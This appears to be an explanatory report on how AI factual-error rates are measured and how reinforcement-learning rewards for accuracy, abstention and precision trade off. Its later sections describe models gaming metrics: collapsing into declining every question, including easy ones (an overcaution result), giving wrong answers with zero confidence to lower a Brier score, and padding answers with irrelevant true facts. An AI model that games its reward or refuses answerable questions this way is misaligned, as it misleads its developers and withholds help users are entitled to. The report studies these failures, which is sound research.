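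None of these rates applies to ordinary questions. If one in 200 everyday questions concerned a false claim of this kind, and a chatbot repeated the claim 28% of the time, about 1.4 of every 1,000 answers would repeat such a claim. The 28% rate is far more relevant to someone who has just seen a false story online and asks a chatbot whether it is true.

Even among tests of false claims, results depend on which claims are used. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is compatible with NewsGuard's January figure, since a chatbot that repeats 28% of false claims still handles most of them properly.

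Full Fact's two tests differ in a similar way. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The models made dozens of major errors, both before and after the charity published its own fact checks. The daily questions in its later report were mostly about public facts and policies, and the results were far less alarming. We can learn little from either test about how the models would have done on the other.

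### Why a count of court cases isn't an error rate

Some of the best-documented AI errors are in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings with AI-generated falsehoods, most often citations of cases that don't exist.

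Each entry is good evidence that somebody relied on an invented source without checking it. But the total can't show how often models invent sources, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. An invented citation enters the database only if someone files it, the judge or the other side notices, the court mentions it in a decision and the decision reaches Charlotin. Lawyers who check their citations before filing don't appear in the database, even if the model invented half of those citations.

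The number of court cases involving invented citations can rise even as models improve. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI in one year, and courts catch invented citations in 0.1% of them, or 100 cases. If a few years later there are a million such filings and the share has fallen to 0.05%, there will be 500 cases. The number would also rise if judges checked citations more carefully, even if the models stayed the same.

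To calculate a failure rate, we need a test with a known number of attempts. HalluHard's legal questions provide one, but the test counts wrong page numbers as failures, and courts are unlikely to write decisions about those.

### Error rates on real traffic

Developers can sample real questions from users, which should solve the problem of choosing what to ask. OpenAI did this for the GPT-5 system card and reported a major factual error in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o and 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's thinking version.

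The first of these figures is very close to the broadcasters' result. In their audit, journalists found significant inaccuracies, not counting misquotations, in 135 of 678 answers (20%) from ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. The match could be a coincidence, because the prompts, graders and definitions all differed. But it suggests that the journalists weren't unusually harsh about facts, and that the large gap between "45% of AI answers" and OpenAI's rates comes mostly from the audit's other criteria and from newer models.

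OpenAI's more recent tests, of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, included conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such prompts aren't typical traffic, and a relative improvement on them doesn't show how often the models make errors in ordinary use.

Flagged conversations have a much higher error rate than a random sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and users flag 10% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. The flagged set then has 50 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so its error rate is 34%, compared with 5% for all answers.

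This kind of selection can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 5% of all prompts wrong, but never the same ones. The newer model would get every prompt that the older one failed right, even though the two are equally accurate overall. Real models share many of their errors, which makes the bias smaller. Grading both models the same way on a random sample of recent traffic would avoid it.

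The sources differ as much in what they divide by as in what they count as a failure.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, combined rate | A significant problem on any of five criteria | 2,709 answers to 30 popular news questions |
| EBU and BBC, accuracy | An inaccuracy or misquotation that could materially mislead | The same 2,709 answers |
| EBU and BBC, quotations | A significantly inaccurate quotation | The 1,053 answers that quoted someone |
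| Forum AI, combined rate | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | Answers to election questions |
| Forum AI, factual errors | At least one factual error | Answers to election questions |
| Full Fact | Falling short on any of five criteria, including consistency | Daily answers to 22 questions over ten weeks |
| NewsGuard, monitor | Repeating a false claim | Replies to prompts about known false claims |
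| Sadeghi and colleagues | Repeating a false claim or not answering | Replies to such prompts in seven languages |
| Charlotin's database | A court decision about AI-generated falsehoods in a filing | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 by claim | A factual error | Claims in responses to sampled ChatGPT traffic |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 by response | At least one major factual error | Responses to sampled ChatGPT traffic |
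| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | A factual error, by claim and by response | Claims and responses on three sets of difficult prompts |

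## What happens when a model is trained to do well on one metric?

Training a language model to score better on one factuality metric often makes it score worse on another. Rewarding only accuracy can make the model give more wrong answers, and rewarding only precision can make its answers less relevant. But some training methods have improved two metrics at once.

### New versions that gain on one metric and lose on another

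Two model upgrades in 2026 changed accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in very different ways. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) and its announcement of Grok 4.5, except for Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which comes from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
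|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 53 | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong (derived) | 40 | 24 | 16 | 26 |
| Declined or partly correct (derived) | 6 | 23 | 49 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 50% | 25% | 54% |
| Attempted accuracy (derived) | 57% | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Net score | 13 | 30 | 18 | 26 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but it declined to answer many of the questions that Gemini 3 Pro had answered wrongly.

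Grok's hallucination rate more than doubled from version 4.3 to 4.5, but roughly two thirds of its attempted answers were correct in both versions. Grok 4.5 answered about 27 more questions per 100, and about 64% of those extra answers were correct. It therefore scores higher than Grok 4.3 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 points.

These comparisons don't show what caused the changes. Artificial Analysis notes that Grok 4.5 is three times larger than Grok 4.3, and that larger models commonly know more but are also more confident. But a new version may also have different training data and post-training, and comparing two released models can't separate these effects.

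Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, lost some accuracy as it became more cautious. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50%, five percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### Rewarding correct answers and "I don't know"

Controlled experiments train the same model with different rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

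Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards:

- binary: +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else;
- ternary: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The binary reward gives −1 both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer, so it does not favor declining over answering wrongly. The ternary reward, which uses the same values as the net score, scores declining higher than a wrong answer.

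The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B without documents, averaged over four sets of questions. The baselines include two kinds of training by imitation. The first trains the model to copy the answer key. The second, R-Tuning, does the same but changes the answer to "I don't know" for every question that the model failed in all 256 tries.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined (derived) | Net score | Hallucination rate, AA-Omniscience formula (derived) |
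|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 | 78% |
| Copying the answer key | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 | 42% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 | 100% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 | 30% |

The binary reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but it added 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the models stopped abstaining. The ternary reward removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by only about one per 100 questions. The models were small, but this is much stronger evidence than the comparison of Gemini versions that a reward can change how often a model guesses.

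Accuracy and caution can also improve together. When the same model could read retrieved documents, the ternary reward raised its average accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. The binary reward still gave the highest accuracy, 52.2%.

Wei and colleagues also tried either adding or subtracting half a point when the model declined to answer. These results are for CRAG, the set of questions used in training, with documents provided.

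| Reward for declining | Correct (derived) | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of zero for declining strikes the best balance, but they judged the three versions by the net score, which also gives zero for declining. If declining earns half a point, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 for wrong answers sets the same threshold, and at that penalty the version trained with the half-point reward scores highest.

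### When a model learns to decline too much

The ternary reward doesn't always work so well. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on questions that people had typed into Google. Accuracy fell early in training, and in the run with the smallest batches the model soon declined every question.

They attribute this to questions, common early in training, on which all of the model's attempts are either wrong or abstentions. Abstaining always gets the higher reward on these questions. Once the model abstains every time, all its attempts get the same reward and it stops learning.

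The paper's own reward depends on whether any of the model's attempts at a question is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns +1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns -1. If none is, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns -1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain too early.

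| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score (derived) | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | 44.3 |
| Llama, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | 26.0 |
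| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | 51.3 |

The reliability score is the share of questions attempted times the share not answered wrongly, plus the share declined times the share answered correctly. KARL has the higher reliability score for both models, but the ternary reward has the higher net score for Qwen. Qwen trained with KARL gave 14 more correct answers and 19 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Qwen trained with the ternary reward. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

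*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can even stop answering questions it would get right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions where answering all of them would lose points overall. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 100% to under 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

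The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A model doesn't learn a separate behavior for each question, so training on questions it should decline can also make it decline questions it should answer.

The mathematics explains why the model then gets stuck. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers, *q* the chance that its answer is correct and *k* the penalty for a wrong answer. The reward changes the model's tendency to answer (the log-odds of *p*) with a force of

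*p*(1 − *p*) × [*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)]

The bracket is the expected score for answering, so it is positive on the easy questions. But when *p* is 0.001, the factor in front, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks the force to about a thousandth of the bracket. Developers usually add a second force that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this force contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. In a single run, a larger model with seven billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

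The average reward can rise during such a collapse, because a model that declines every question scores zero, which is better than a negative score. A developer who tracked only the average reward would think the model was steadily improving.

Che and colleagues argue that Wei and colleagues may have avoided the problem because answering every question didn't lose points on their training data. With documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model started with a net score of 5.3 on CRAG, while Gao and colleagues' model started at −16.6. This can't be the whole explanation, since the ternary reward also worked without documents, where the starting score on CRAG was −4.4.

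The penalty a developer sets for wrong answers may also differ from the one the model effectively learns from. Suppose a model answers in one of 16 tries at a question and declines in the other 15. GRPO, the training method behind TruthRL and KARL, subtracts the average reward of the 16 tries from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The one answer then gets about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A model that seldom answers therefore learns to answer when it is at least 50% sure, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set the threshold at 90%.

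### Other ways to teach abstention

Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The software hides answers with confidence below a chosen threshold only when people use the model.

A model rewarded only for lowering the Brier score of its confidence reports can increase its reward by giving wrong answers on purpose. If it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in each answer, its Brier score is 0.21. It could get a perfect score of 0 by giving only wrong answers with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues remove this incentive by adding a reward of two points for each correct answer. In their tests, accuracy and the Brier score improved together, and the model answered more questions. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, though, so it is unclear whether the method works when a model states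 its confidence in words.

Other methods adjust the reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search, and gives a larger reward for declining questions the model is less likely to get right. This reward falls if the model has been declining too often. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user sets a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and declining earns 2*t* − 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above *t*.

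### Raising precision by saying less or changing the subject

A model that writes long answers can also avoid errors simply by making fewer claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each prompt and then trained it on the most precise one. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

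They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

The first part is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

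VeriScore counts the claims. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so the researchers rewrote it to take less than five seconds.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
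| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims, although the total number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40. GPT-4o judged these answers worse than the original model's. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers even less favorably.

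The model had learned to include true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Neither precision nor a count of supported claims would detect this problem.

With the reward for quality, precision rose by 23 points, the number of supported claims rose by 23%, and GPT-4o rated the new answers slightly better. This is good evidence that training can raise precision without reducing detail or relevance. But both training and testing used versions of VeriScore, and no people checked the answers, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore counts as supported.

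*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar safeguards. It combines a checklist of facts with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

Training for other skills doesn't necessarily improve factual accuracy either. On the same six benchmarks, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming neglects factual accuracy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tries to fix this by rewarding the factual accuracy of each reasoning step as well as the final answer.

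### Which second metric exposes the shortcut?

R-Tuning can make a model decline most questions. After Wei and colleagues used it to train a model on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but its accuracy also fell, from 83.0% to 2.4%.

| Shortcut | Metric that improves | Metric that exposes it |
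|---|---|---|
| Declining more often | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
| Guessing when unsure | Accuracy | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
| Writing less | Precision | Recall, or the number of supported claims |
| Adding true but irrelevant facts | Precision and the number of supported claims | A rating of relevance or overall quality |
| Giving wrong answers with no confidence | Brier score | Accuracy |

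Answer length is a poor check on detail, since a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims.

A model can do worse on the second metric without taking a shortcut, because a cautious model should decline some questions that it could have guessed correctly. The size of the loss matters. Losing one correct answer to avoid 33 wrong ones, as Llama without documents did with the ternary reward, is worthwhile for most purposes.

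### Should several metrics become one score?

Reinforcement learning requires a single score for each answer. A developer who wants a model to be accurate, cautious and detailed has to decide how much each quality counts toward that score, even if nobody publishes the weighting.

Buyers can also benefit from a single number, because few have time to compare dozens of models on every test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* argues that the company's Intelligence Index is the most useful summary of its kind, but says it may not fit every use. A combined score can be harder to game than one of its parts, since a model that declines every question scores zero for accuracy.

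The main objection is that the choice of weights can determine the result. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its index in January 2026, accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat. In October, version 5 raised the weight of accuracy to 10% and lowered that of the hallucination rate to 5%.

The upgrade from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 raised accuracy by 17 points and the hallucination rate by 29 points. Those changes lower the index by about 0.75 points under the January weights but raise it by 0.25 under the October weights. Grok's net score rose by 8 points. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and hallucination rate separately, so readers can see why the results differ.

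The FACTS Score gives its four parts equal weight, which is simple but still a choice. The average rose by 6.7 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, even though the Grounding score fell. For a company that only wants summaries of its own documents, Grounding is the relevant score, and the older model did better on it.

Equal weights also let developers raise the FACTS Score by improving whichever part is easiest. Four more points on any one part add one point to the score. If recalling obscure facts is easier to improve than staying faithful to a document, a developer who trains for the average has little reason to work on faithfulness.
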